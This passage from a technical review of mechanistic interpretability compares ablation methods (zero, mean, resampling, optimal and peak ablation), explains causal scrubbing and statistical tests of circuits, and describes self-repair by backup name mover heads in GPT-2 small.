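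Some researchers reduce the problem by including the fully ablated model in the formula. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the score and "nothing" means that every unit is ablated. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4, and full resampling from prompts with the opposite answer brings it to −4. A circuit that scores 0 has a faithfulness of 0% by the simple ratio, but 50% by this formula, because it has resisted half of the push towards the wrong answer. The correction puts different ablations on a common scale. It can't make them delete the same information.

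The same paper also measures completeness by ablating only the circuit. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should perform no better than when all of it is ablated.

### The ablation helps define the task

Besides showing that scores are unstable, Miller and colleagues argued that a set of prompts does not determine a single best circuit, even when researchers know exactly how the network works.

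The evidence comes from networks built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. One such network outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". We know from the program that one attention head uses only positional information from the input, which doesn't depend on what the characters are. Resampling the connection to that head therefore preserves the information it uses, so under resampling the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit. Under zero ablation it does, because zeroing the connection destroys the positional information.

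*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had used such networks to grade three search algorithms. All three used or approximated resampling, but the answer key listed the connections that the network needs under zero ablation, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. After Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and replaced the key with one based on resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

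This may also help explain Conmy and colleagues' earlier finding that zeros sometimes recovered circuits better than corrupted activations did. A search that uses zeros has an advantage when the "correct" circuit is defined by assuming zeros. This explanation covers only the compiled networks, though. For trained models, the "correct" circuits come from researchers' own ablations, so a higher score for one method may mean only that it resembles the method those researchers used.

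Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task." In the IOI case, zero ablation is suitable if researchers want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. If they take that behavior for granted and want to know how the model chooses between the names, mean ablation is more suitable.

The reader who questioned mean ablation was more optimistic, concluding that a clear enough question has a correct ablation. Zero ablation suits the question of how to rebuild a behaviour from scratch. Mean and resampling ablation estimate what happens in a typical case over a chosen distribution, and studying the worst case means looking for the most damaging replacement. (Researchers can also choose a constant by optimisation, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024).) The authors agreed that this was what they had meant. Matching the ablation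 to the question helps in choosing a method, but it doesn't remove the problem of artifacts, because zeros may suit the question perfectly and still break later layers for unrelated reasons.

### Which findings survive a change of method

If the choice of ablation can change a circuit's score this much, it may also change a study's conclusions. Some researchers have recently checked this by repeating their experiments with another replacement value.

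Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* whether models use different mechanisms to copy rare and common words. In their task, the model reads six words, then ten distractors, then the first five words again, and must supply the sixth. The researchers extracted circuits for four bands of word frequency and a mixed control, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their algorithm removes connections that have little effect on the output when resampled.

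The circuits for different bands contained different connections. To test whether these connections were specialised, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. They then compared the accuracy gain on the added connections' own band with the gain on the others. The table gives both gains in percentage points.

| Model | Resampling: own / other | Mean: own / other | Zero: own / other |
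|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.2 / 9.9 | 11.5 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 |
| 160M | 30.4 / 28.2 | 40.1 / 38.6 | 12.7 / 12.7 |
| 410M | 45.0 / 43.4 | 36.1 / 29.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| 1B | 51.3 / 48.5 | 42.7 / 35.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| 1.4B | 75.6 / 73.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 |

Under resampling, connections helped their own band slightly more in every model, a statistically significant advantage (p ≤ 0.028). Under mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model (p ≥ 0.093), and under zero ablation it almost disappeared. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling probably produced the small advantage and that it is not a sign of specialised computation.

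The table only partly supports this. In the three largest models, the advantage is larger under mean ablation than under resampling (6.8 points against 1.6 in the 410M model, for example). The mean-ablation advantage lost statistical significance because the measurements became less certain. Mean ablation also reduced the core circuit's accuracy to near zero in these models, so the gains start from that baseline.

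The zero-ablation results are even harder to use, because accuracy in the larger models fell so close to chance that we can't tell which connections help with rare words. Only the 160M model gives a useful comparison, and there the two gains are equal. There is stronger evidence for the broader finding that connections found for one band mostly help the others too. Under mean ablation, the gain on other bands was still 66 to 96% of the gain on the connections' own band.

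This study also found a large difference between testing nodes and testing edges. Accuracy was up to 85 points higher when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each component in the core than when they kept only the selected connections. For the IOI circuit, testing edges had instead raised the score, so neither method always gives higher scores.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found much better agreement. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, some made of whole components and others of individual MLP neurons. They zeroed each circuit and compared the damage with that from zeroing a random set of the same size and type. Circuits made of whole components were often necessary for their task but not specific to it, since ablating another task's circuit did about as much harm. Neuron circuits were much more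 specific.

The rerun replaced activations with their averages over the target task's corrupted prompts, and the main findings held. For component circuits, accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method used to find the circuit. Under mean ablation, the average gap between the harm to a circuit's own task and the harm to other tasks grew from 29.4 to 36.1 points for one kind of neuron circuit, and from 26.8 to 30.7 for the other. The two ablations disagreed most on the addition task and in two Llama models. In those models, one kind of neuron circuit looked less necessary under mean ablation (0.36 and 0.39) than under zero ablation (0.49 and 0.48).

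The design probably helps explain this stability. Li and Subramani ablated a small circuit and left the rest of the model running, whereas a faithfulness test ablates almost everything else. They also subtracted the effect of ablating a random set in the same way, which should remove some of the general damage. The high correlation for component circuits may be less reassuring than it looks, because many of those circuits consist largely of whole MLP layers. If removing those layers severely damages the model's performance whatever the replacement, the two methods will agree without revealing much about the task.

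Smaller checks have had mixed results:

- *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one restored ordinary addition completely, whether the researchers used zeros, averages or values specific to each prompt.
- *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found close agreement between zeros and means for operations that combine two strings, but not for operations on a single string.
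- *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found faithfulness more variable under zeros in two Llama models. In the larger one, a comparison set of heads had high faithfulness on its own, although removing it did much less harm than removing the circuit.
- *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) returned to the IOI circuit and tried to identify its backup heads by ablating heads one at a time. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1, zeros scored 0.603, resampling 0.691 and means 0.753.

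Agreement between zero and mean ablation is also weak evidence when the mean is close to zero. If the component in the first example had output −1 or +1, the two ablations would have been identical. A similar case appears in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* by Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), who damaged language models by zeroing weights, the fixed numbers a model learns in training, and classified the resulting errors with a test for language disorders. As a check on one model, Gemma-3-1B-IT, they replaced the same weights with the average of the whole weight matrix.

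The replacement values had a combined size only 0.2% that of the weights they replaced, so the change in the model's next-token predictions was almost the same as with zeros. The contrast between damage to attention and to MLP layers also pointed in a similar direction. Averages over single rows or columns of the matrix were somewhat larger, and using them made the generated text differ more from the text produced with zeros. Roll and colleagues conclude only that zero is not uniquely responsible for the size of the disturbance. The result is weak evidence about activations, whose averages can be far from zero.

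Comparing ablation methods on one circuit is more informative when the replacement values really differ and the set of components stays fixed. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) removes a fixed set of heads, patches the same set in two directions, and reports how much the measured effect depends on the operation. It does not assume that one circuit will be correct under all of these operations.

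## Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson replace a component's activation with the constant that degrades the model's output least, and take the remaining degradation as the component's importance. Researchers who ablate with zeros, averages or resampled values instead choose the replacement without checking its effect on the output.

### Missing and misleading information

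Li and Janson begin by asking how well the model could have done on a task without the component. If two replacements for the component both carry no information about the input, but one does more damage, the extra damage can't come from losing the component's information, because both replacements remove all of it.

Replacing a component's output can do damage in two ways, called deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that the component computed and later layers needed. Spoofing occurs when the replacement inserts false information. This may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with information from other components, so that later activations take values that never arose in training.

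The paper's example is a classifier that sees only two inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier gives each label a probability of one half, and the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If we instead copy in the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite, even though the copied value is one the component naturally takes.

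Li and Janson do not require a replacement to be on distribution. They argue that nearly any intervention fails that test, so what matters is how later layers respond. Grant and colleagues later made a similar distinction between harmless and pernicious divergence.

A network could also learn to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing if its developers randomly switched components off during training (a technique called dropout). But this would produce a different network, probably a more redundant one, and the aim is to understand the existing network.

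### The formula and the inequality

Let X be a random input from the task, f(X) the model's ordinary output, and f(X, a) its output when the component is fixed at a. The expected loss for a given constant is

g(a) = E[L(f(X, a), f(X))],

where L is usually the KL divergence between the two outputs. The optimal constant and the importance score are

a* = argmin g(a), Δ_opt = g(a*).

Zero ablation scores g(0) and mean ablation scores g(E[A]), where A is the component's natural output. Both are values of g, so neither can be below its minimum. Resampling draws A from an unrelated input, independently of X, so its expected loss is an average of values of g:

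E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*).

The inequality covers only replacement activations that are independent of X. It doesn't cover an activation copied from a matched prompt, because that prompt shares most of its words with X and the activation can pass on useful information about X. The guarantee also holds only on the data used to choose the constant, and only for the true minimum. Li and Janson approximate that minimum by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent.

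The component from the previous section that outputs 4 or 6 shows what the optimum looks like. If the next unit computes ReLU(a − 5), it outputs 0 or 1 on real inputs. Measured by squared error at that unit, zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling all cost 0.5 on average. The best constant is 5.5, which makes the unit output 0.5 every time and costs 0.25. The component never outputs 5.5, but this value makes the next unit hedge. (If the later computation were linear, the mean would be the best constant under squared error. Li and Janson present their method as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks.)

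The other unit in that example computes |a − b|, where b always equals a, so its natural output is 0. With the best constant, 5, the unit outputs 1 on every input. Because the unit needed no information about the input to output 0, this entire score is spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that when a component normally carries strong, exact information, there may be no constant that hedges. Their method therefore reduces spoofing but does not eliminate it.

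### Scores on the IOI task

Li and Janson scored all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, one at a time. They compared the optimal constant with the standard replacements and with activations from matched prompts in which random, distinct names replaced the originals.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal score as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
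|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, choosing a better constant removes two thirds of the mean-ablation score and almost nine tenths of the zero-ablation score. By the argument above, the part removed cannot be due to missing information. This is the paper's strongest result because it holds even if some spoofing remains in the optimal score.

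The correlations are weaker evidence because matched prompts, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods, are not a ground truth and can also give the model misleading information. For at least half of the components, the matched-prompt score is close to the optimal score or below it. The average matched-prompt score is still more than eight times the average optimal score, so the other components must account for nearly all of the difference.

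### Circuits with fitted constants

Testing a circuit with optimal ablation requires fitting constants for everything outside the circuit, and the best constants depend on which connections the circuit keeps. A search that removes connections one by one would have to refit the constants at every step. Li and Janson therefore developed uniform gradient sampling, a search algorithm that gives each of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small a probability of belonging to the circuit. It runs the model with some connections partly ablated and adjusts the probabilities and the constants together.

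For circuits of 1,000 connections on the IOI task, the loss was 32% lower under optimal constants than under matched prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compared better under optimal constants. Under the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less loss than theirs, but under optimal constants the best circuit of the same size had 29% less. On the task of completing a range of years, the reductions were 70 to 84% under the other methods and 42% under optimal constants.

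Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made carefully researched circuits look poor. That may be right, but fitted constants could also compensate for connections a circuit lacks, which would make good and mediocre circuits look more alike than they should.

They checked whether the constants could produce the behaviour from arbitrary parts. Random IOI circuits of 400 to 500 connections had an average loss of 2.72 under optimal constants, against 0.18 for the circuit their search had found. Under mean ablation, the losses were 4.53 and 0.26. Fitting the constants thus cut the random circuits' loss by 40% compared with using the mean, but left it far above the loss of the circuit they had found. They fitted these constants for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, though a smaller check suggested that random circuits would gain little from more. The test rules out the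 possibility that the constants can produce the behaviour from any random circuit, but not that they compensate for small flaws in a circuit that is already mostly right.

### Tracing facts without noise

Optimal ablation can also replace the noise in causal tracing. Li and Janson overwrote the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a fitted constant, using GPT-2 XL and an enlarged version of the facts dataset from Meng and colleagues. They fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant. Because the constant is the same for every subject, it removes the traces of the subject that noise leaves in place.

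Optimal ablation produced a map with sharper contrasts than noise did. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the most any five-layer window recovered under noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 7.0% under noise and 1.7% under optimal ablation.

However, "optimal" has a different meaning here. Li and Janson fitted the constant separately for each component they tested, to make the answer as probable as possible *after* they restored that component. High peaks are partly to be expected from this procedure. The low values in the middle layers are more convincing, because the fitting favoured high values there too.

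The experiment also suggests that earlier subject tokens matter more than Meng and colleagues thought, which agrees with what Zhang and Nanda found when they changed the metric. Under noise, restoring five MLP layers at the last subject token alone recovered up to 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at all subject tokens. With the constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%.

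### What a fitted constant can do

The loss function mostly prevents the constant from improving the model, even though the constant is chosen for its effect on the output. The loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the full model's, so becoming more accurate than the full model counts as an error. The constant also carries no information about the particular prompt. When ablating a head, Li and Janson fit the constant within the small space of vectors that the head can write to the residual stream, so it cannot push the stream in directions outside that space.

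A constant can still switch on a computation that the model doesn't normally use for the task. The circuit experiments fitted about 19,000 numbers at once to keep the output close to the original, and the objective didn't reward keeping the intermediate steps normal. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because a model that kept many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity.

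The backup heads in the IOI circuit and the alternative sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found suggest that such redundancy is common. Trained interventions can also use pathways that are inactive on natural inputs, as later sections describe. A low Δ_opt therefore shows that the model *can* manage without the component's information, but not whether it normally does.

A constant that is best on average may also suit individual prompts badly. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) considers pairs of inputs on which a component takes two different values, with midpoint m and difference d. Replacing the component with v then applies a "dose" of

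2(m − v)/d.

The same v gives a larger dose to a pair whose values are close together than to one whose values are far apart. The paper makes this point about zero, mean and resampling ablation, but the arithmetic applies to any constant, including a fitted one.

### Replacing a neuron with its most common value

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, also divide the damage from ablation into lost information and "noise" from pushing the model out of distribution. Their remedy, peak ablation, sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and replaces the activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin, without using the model's output. They suppose that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that this value is usually the most common one.

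They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in three language models and an image classifier. The table shows percent accuracy with half of the neurons ablated.

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Best resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 24.8 |
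| ViT (images) | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the language models, but it beat mean ablation by only a point or two, and some of these gaps are no larger than the variation between random choices of neurons. With 90% of neurons ablated in RoBERTa, peak ablation did worst of the three constants, at 6.4% against 10.5% for the mean and 11.2% for zero. The small differences are unsurprising because most neurons are centred near zero, so the three constants are nearly equal. Resampling did very badly here, but the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels, so this is weak evidence about resampling from ordinary prompts.

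Peak ablation doesn't fit its constant to the model's output, so it avoids the main objection to optimal ablation. It has a different weakness when a neuron has two peaks, as some in RoBERTa do. For the component that outputs 4 or 6 equally often, peak ablation must use one of those values, so the model treats half of the inputs as if they were the other kind. Because the peak is also a constant, the inequality implies that it can't give a lower loss than the optimal constant when both are evaluated on the same data with the same loss function.

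### Later tests and uses

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides the most direct independent test. It scores a search method by how far its circuits fall from perfect faithfulness across many circuit sizes. A score of 0 is ideal, and random circuits score about 0.7. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, one fast search method scored 0.03 with matched prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, the scores were 0.07, 0.21 and 0.11, in the same order. Overall, optimal constants did about as well as means, and matched prompts did better than either.

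This comparison favours matched prompts, because the benchmark also used them to grade the circuits. Its developers also fitted the constants in advance, instead of jointly with the circuit as Li and Janson recommend, because joint fitting took too much compute. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, where methods are graded on how well they rank the true connections above the others. On this model, plain averages scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and matched prompts 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Neither result shows an advantage of optimal constants over plain averages for finding circuits.

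Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They rewrite transformers as programs, then prune the programs with a method based on Li and Janson's search, replacing removed inputs with constants. They accept a program only if it makes the same predictions as the original model on at least 90% of inputs. Because the models are small and trained on formal tasks, a short program could plausibly describe what they compute.

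Optimal ablation has been slow to spread elsewhere. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses zero ablation and leaves optimal constants to future work. Li and Subramani describe the method but don't use it. One likely reason is the computation it requires, which *MIB* found impractical on its larger models. There appear to be no later tests of peak ablation.

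Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separate the effect of losing a block's content from the effect of disturbing the network, without fitting anything. Mean ablation amounts to adding a vector to a block's output. For comparison, they add the same vector with its entries shuffled, which disturbs the network by the same amount at the same place but has no relation to what the block computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the shuffled one, the block's content mattered.

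In DeiT-Small, an image classifier built only from attention and MLP layers, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled version did. In the smallest version of MambaVision, which mixes attention with another kind of layer, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero. Someone running only an ordinary ablation would have attributed the lost accuracy to those blocks, although a meaningless change of the same size lowered accuracy about as much. The losses averaged only 0.34 points per block, so there was little room for an effect of content.

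## Causal scrubbing

Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a component, but not what the component contributes. Causal scrubbing tests a more detailed claim. A researcher states which feature of the input each component represents. The procedure then swaps activations between inputs wherever, if the researcher is right, the swap should make no difference. Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues introduced the method in 2022 in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.)

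### The procedure on a small example

A hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computations, a simpler graph of features, and a mapping that pairs features with components of the model. Any component not paired with a feature is unimportant under the hypothesis.

In a slightly simplified version of Redwood Research's example, a model receives three numbers and must answer whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Components A, B and C feed into a final component, D. The hypothesis is that A checks the first number, B checks the second, C is irrelevant, and D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Take (5, 6, 7) as the reference input, for which the right answer is "yes". The procedure works backwards from the output:

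1. D should represent "yes", so draw another input with that answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On (8, 0, 4) the first number passes and the second doesn't. For A, draw an input whose first number passes, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, draw one whose second number fails, such as (9, 2, 1). For C, any input will do.
3. Only the first number should matter to A, so keep the 4 and take the other two numbers from a random input. A might then receive (4, 8, 5). In the same way, B might receive (7, 2, 0).
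4. Run A, B and C on these inputs, pass their outputs to D, and score the result against the reference answer, "yes".

If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "yes". If A also responds to the third number, the swapped-in 5 may change the answer. The researcher repeats this for many reference inputs and computes the share of performance recovered:

1 − (L_scrubbed − L_model) / (L_shuffled − L_model).

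L is the average loss, and L_shuffled is the loss when the model's outputs are randomly reassigned among the inputs.

### Real values, new combinations

Redwood Research chose resampling because calling a component "unimportant" should mean that its output carries no relevant information about the particular input. Later layers may still rely on the output's usual range and spread. If they never used the output at all, a researcher could replace it with enormous numbers without any effect, but in practice this would wreck the model. Replacing the output with its value on a random input keeps the range and spread but breaks the connection with the original input.

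Replacing a component's activation with zero or its mean can worsen or improve a model's performance in misleading ways. Suppose a model gives larger estimates when a component is fixed at its mean, a value it never naturally takes. Mean ablation will then hurt the model on data where it usually guesses too high and help it where it usually guesses too low, even if the component is irrelevant in both cases.

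Resampling keeps a model on distribution only in a limited sense. Every value the procedure inserts comes from a real input, but A's output on (4, 8, 5) may be new, because those three numbers may never occur together in the dataset. D then receives outputs from several such mixtures. The procedure preserves the combinations of features named in the hypothesis, so "first passes, second fails" reaches D as often as it occurs in the data. It randomizes everything else as much as this constraint allows.

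This can make a hypothesis fail for the wrong reason. A later unit may fire only when two components disagree, like the unit that computes |a − b| in the earlier ablation example, and the two components never disagree on a real input. If the hypothesis leaves out the feature that both components record, scrubbing can take their values from inputs that differ in that feature. The unit then fires, and the score may fall even if the hypothesis is true of every ordinary run.

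### Balanced parentheses

The method's main test used a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, that classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It was right 99.99% of the time on random sequences, of which 26% were balanced. Redwood Research had already studied the model by hand and thought it checked that there are as many opening as closing parentheses and that the nesting depth, counted from the right, never falls below zero.

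| Hypothesis | Performance recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts, and head 2.1 checks the depth | 88% | 88% |
| As above, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the sequence starts with "(" | 93% | 91% |
| Second row, plus where 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% | 87% |
| Second row, plus a separate depth check at each position for 2.1 | 77% | 85% |
| As above, with a corrected account of what an earlier head measures | 84% | 88% |
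| All of the refinements together | 72% | 82% |

The first hypothesis recovered 88% even though it leaves out a check that the model makes. The researchers could not have detected the omission from that number. They knew about the check from plotting the output of head 2.0. Features that usually occur together are hard to tell apart by scrubbing, because a swap that preserves the wrong feature usually preserves the right one too.

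The drop to 77% was more informative. This hypothesis lets the procedure draw a separate input for each position that head 2.1 reads, and a hint of imbalance at a single position can make the head signal "unbalanced". Small errors in the hypothesis therefore accumulate, and the scrubbed model did very badly on balanced sequences. Part of the problem was head 0.0, which measures the share of opening parentheses from a given position onward. The researchers had assumed it ignored earlier positions, but it attends to them somewhat. Correcting for this raised the score to 84%.

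A further experiment went wrong in the opposite direction. Starting from the hypothesis that scored 77%, the researchers split head 2.1's input at each position into parts and drew the parts from different sequences. This made the hypothesis more specific, which permits more swaps and should make it harder to satisfy, but the score rose to 84%. They concluded that the gain was unjustified, because mixing the parts had diluted stray signals of imbalance and so made the hypothesis look better.

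The percentages also make the hypotheses look better than they are. Scrubbing with the combined hypothesis left the model with a loss of 1.22, while a constant guess of "26% likely to be balanced" has a loss of about 0.57. The recovery score is still 72% because the baseline is a very confident model's shuffled answers, which have a loss of 4.30. Redwood Research later acknowledged that a constant guess does better, but argued that the result was still meaningful because the scrubbed model is overconfident, and rescaling its outputs would probably beat the constant. The scrubbed model's accuracy somewhat supports this argument, at 82% compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

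In a second test, the researchers studied how a two-layer model performs induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The usual simple account of induction heads recovered only 35% of performance. Allowing information to travel by several more routes raised this to 86%.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

The hypothesis that the output depends on the entire input always recovers 100%, because it permits no swaps that could do harm. A score therefore has to be interpreted alongside how much the hypothesis rules out. If a single node in the hypothesis stands for "sorts the list", scrubbing can't reveal which sorting algorithm the model uses. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) treats this as a common trap, since a researcher may have an obvious algorithm in mind and forget that the test never checked it. A reply to the paper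 pointed out that scrubbing can distinguish quicksort from mergesort if the hypothesis gives the algorithm's steps separate nodes.

Errors can also cancel. Scheurer and colleagues built a program that adds up a list whose last number is either −1 or +1, and always gets a total 2 too high. They then tested the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number. Scrubbing replaces that number at random, which leaves the error at 2 in half of the cases, lowers it to 0 in a quarter, and raises it to 4 in a quarter. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Looking at the loss on individual inputs would reveal that the hypothesis is false. Errors can cancel this way only if the model makes mistakes, which most language models do.

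Scrubbing with a false hypothesis can even improve a model's performance. In an example from Redwood Research, a model faces easy and hard yes-or-no questions equally often and can't work out the answer to any of them. It guesses on the easy ones, where a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On the hard ones, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" for 0. Its average is 0.25 points. If a researcher claims that the model's output on hard questions represents the correct answer, scrubbing will, half of the time, replace a hard question with an easy one on which the model's guess matches the hard question's correct answer. This raises the average to about 2.6 points.

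The dataset also limits what causal scrubbing can test. If two features always occur together in it, scrubbing cannot show which one a component represents. If no other input shares a feature with the reference input, there is nothing to swap. Components that represent continuous quantities are also hard to test because the method requires exact matches.

Redwood Research said the method isn't guaranteed to reject a hypothesis that is importantly false or incomplete. It proposed having an adversary add whatever detail to the hypothesis changed the score most. In the parentheses experiment, an adversary could have required the parts of head 2.1's input to be sampled together, which would have removed the spurious gain. But the researchers had no general way to combine two hypotheses that divide up a model's computation differently.

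### What became of the method

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have taken a score of 95% as a sign that an explanation was basically right, but he thought lower scores could mean anything from a few missing details to an explanation too incomplete to be useful. He later said these results had persuaded the team to abandon interpretability, and suggested that few others had adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

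Causal scrubbing has influenced later work. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists two popular ways to validate circuits, causal scrubbing and interchange interventions. Kousar and Zia credit causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues place it within a general theory of when a simple algorithm describes a complex model. Interchange interventions can test whether a swap changes the output as predicted, while scrubbing tests only whether permitted swaps leave performance intact. Each approach accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

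Some recent work uses the name "causal scrubbing" for a narrower test. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026), which studies networks that decode speech from brain recordings, copies a chosen block of activations from one recording and fills in the rest from another recording picked at random. This tests where the information is, but not which feature it represents.

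### Statistical tests of circuits

Causal scrubbing produces a score without a standard for how high it should be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead turned the ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
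- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's score on an input should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers added at random.

Two circuits that Tracr compiled into networks passed all three tests, but none of the four circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit beat the full model on 24% of inputs, and the other three did so on 10% or fewer. The test counts wins and ignores their size, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse fails. The IOI circuit and a circuit for completing a range of years also failed the other two tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and 50% of the year-range circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. The main results list a circuit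 that completes Python documentation as passing the minimality test, but the appendix lists fewer than half of its connections as significant.

The induction circuit did best, passing the tests for independence and minimality. But passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not detect a departure from the ideal, which is more likely when the dataset is small or noisy. The measured dependence was 0.001 for both the induction circuit, which passed, and the IOI circuit, which failed. The two values may not be on comparable scales, but the pass could reflect a weak test as easily as a complete circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real discrepancy.

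They also ran easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones, where passing is evidence for the circuit. All four circuits were more faithful than random circuits, including some much larger ones. Strangely, in the ablation tests for the IOI and year-range tasks, replacing the whole model's activations with those from a matched prompt did less harm than replacing only the circuit's. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead. This may be because activations taken entirely from one prompt are consistent with each other, whereas ablating only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts.

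Beating random circuits is an easy test to pass. In the study of rare and common words, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that all 75 of their circuits beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size, even though circuits for the same task contained different connections. A search for the best components will also find some that look good by chance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* therefore shuffles the labels within pairs of inputs, repeats the entire search, and compares the real result with the best result found by chance. Even if the real result is clearly better, heads other than the chosen ones might also work.

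*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends also running the whole analysis on networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and a standard analysis found regions that predicted social emotions. The comparison takes little compute, since 20 randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. It can expose a method that finds structure everywhere, but it can't distinguish between incompatible circuits that each reproduce the behaviour. On toy models, many such circuits remain even after researchers select for both faithfulness and small size. The paper proposes a richer set of interventions to address this, including interchange interventions, which separate rival explanations better than ablation does.

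Several of these problems come from sampling. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) avoids sampling by using an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A more faithful explanation should allow a tighter bound, so lucky swaps on some inputs can't offset errors on others. The paper proves such bounds for one-layer models that find the largest of several numbers. Extending the method is hard because the proof must allow for the worst case of every small error that the explanation leaves out, and these errors compound.

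## Self-repair and interaction effects

When researchers overwrite one component, every later component computes from an altered residual stream, so the later outputs change too. Some of those changes offset the damage, so a component that contributes a lot to the network's output can look unimportant when researchers ablate it. Ablating one component can also make another look essential even though it normally contributes little.

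### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads copy "Mary" into the output. They then searched for heads that affected the logits directly after the removal, and called the eight strongest the backup name movers.

Before the ablation, four of these eight heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small had learned to compensate because its developers trained it with dropout.

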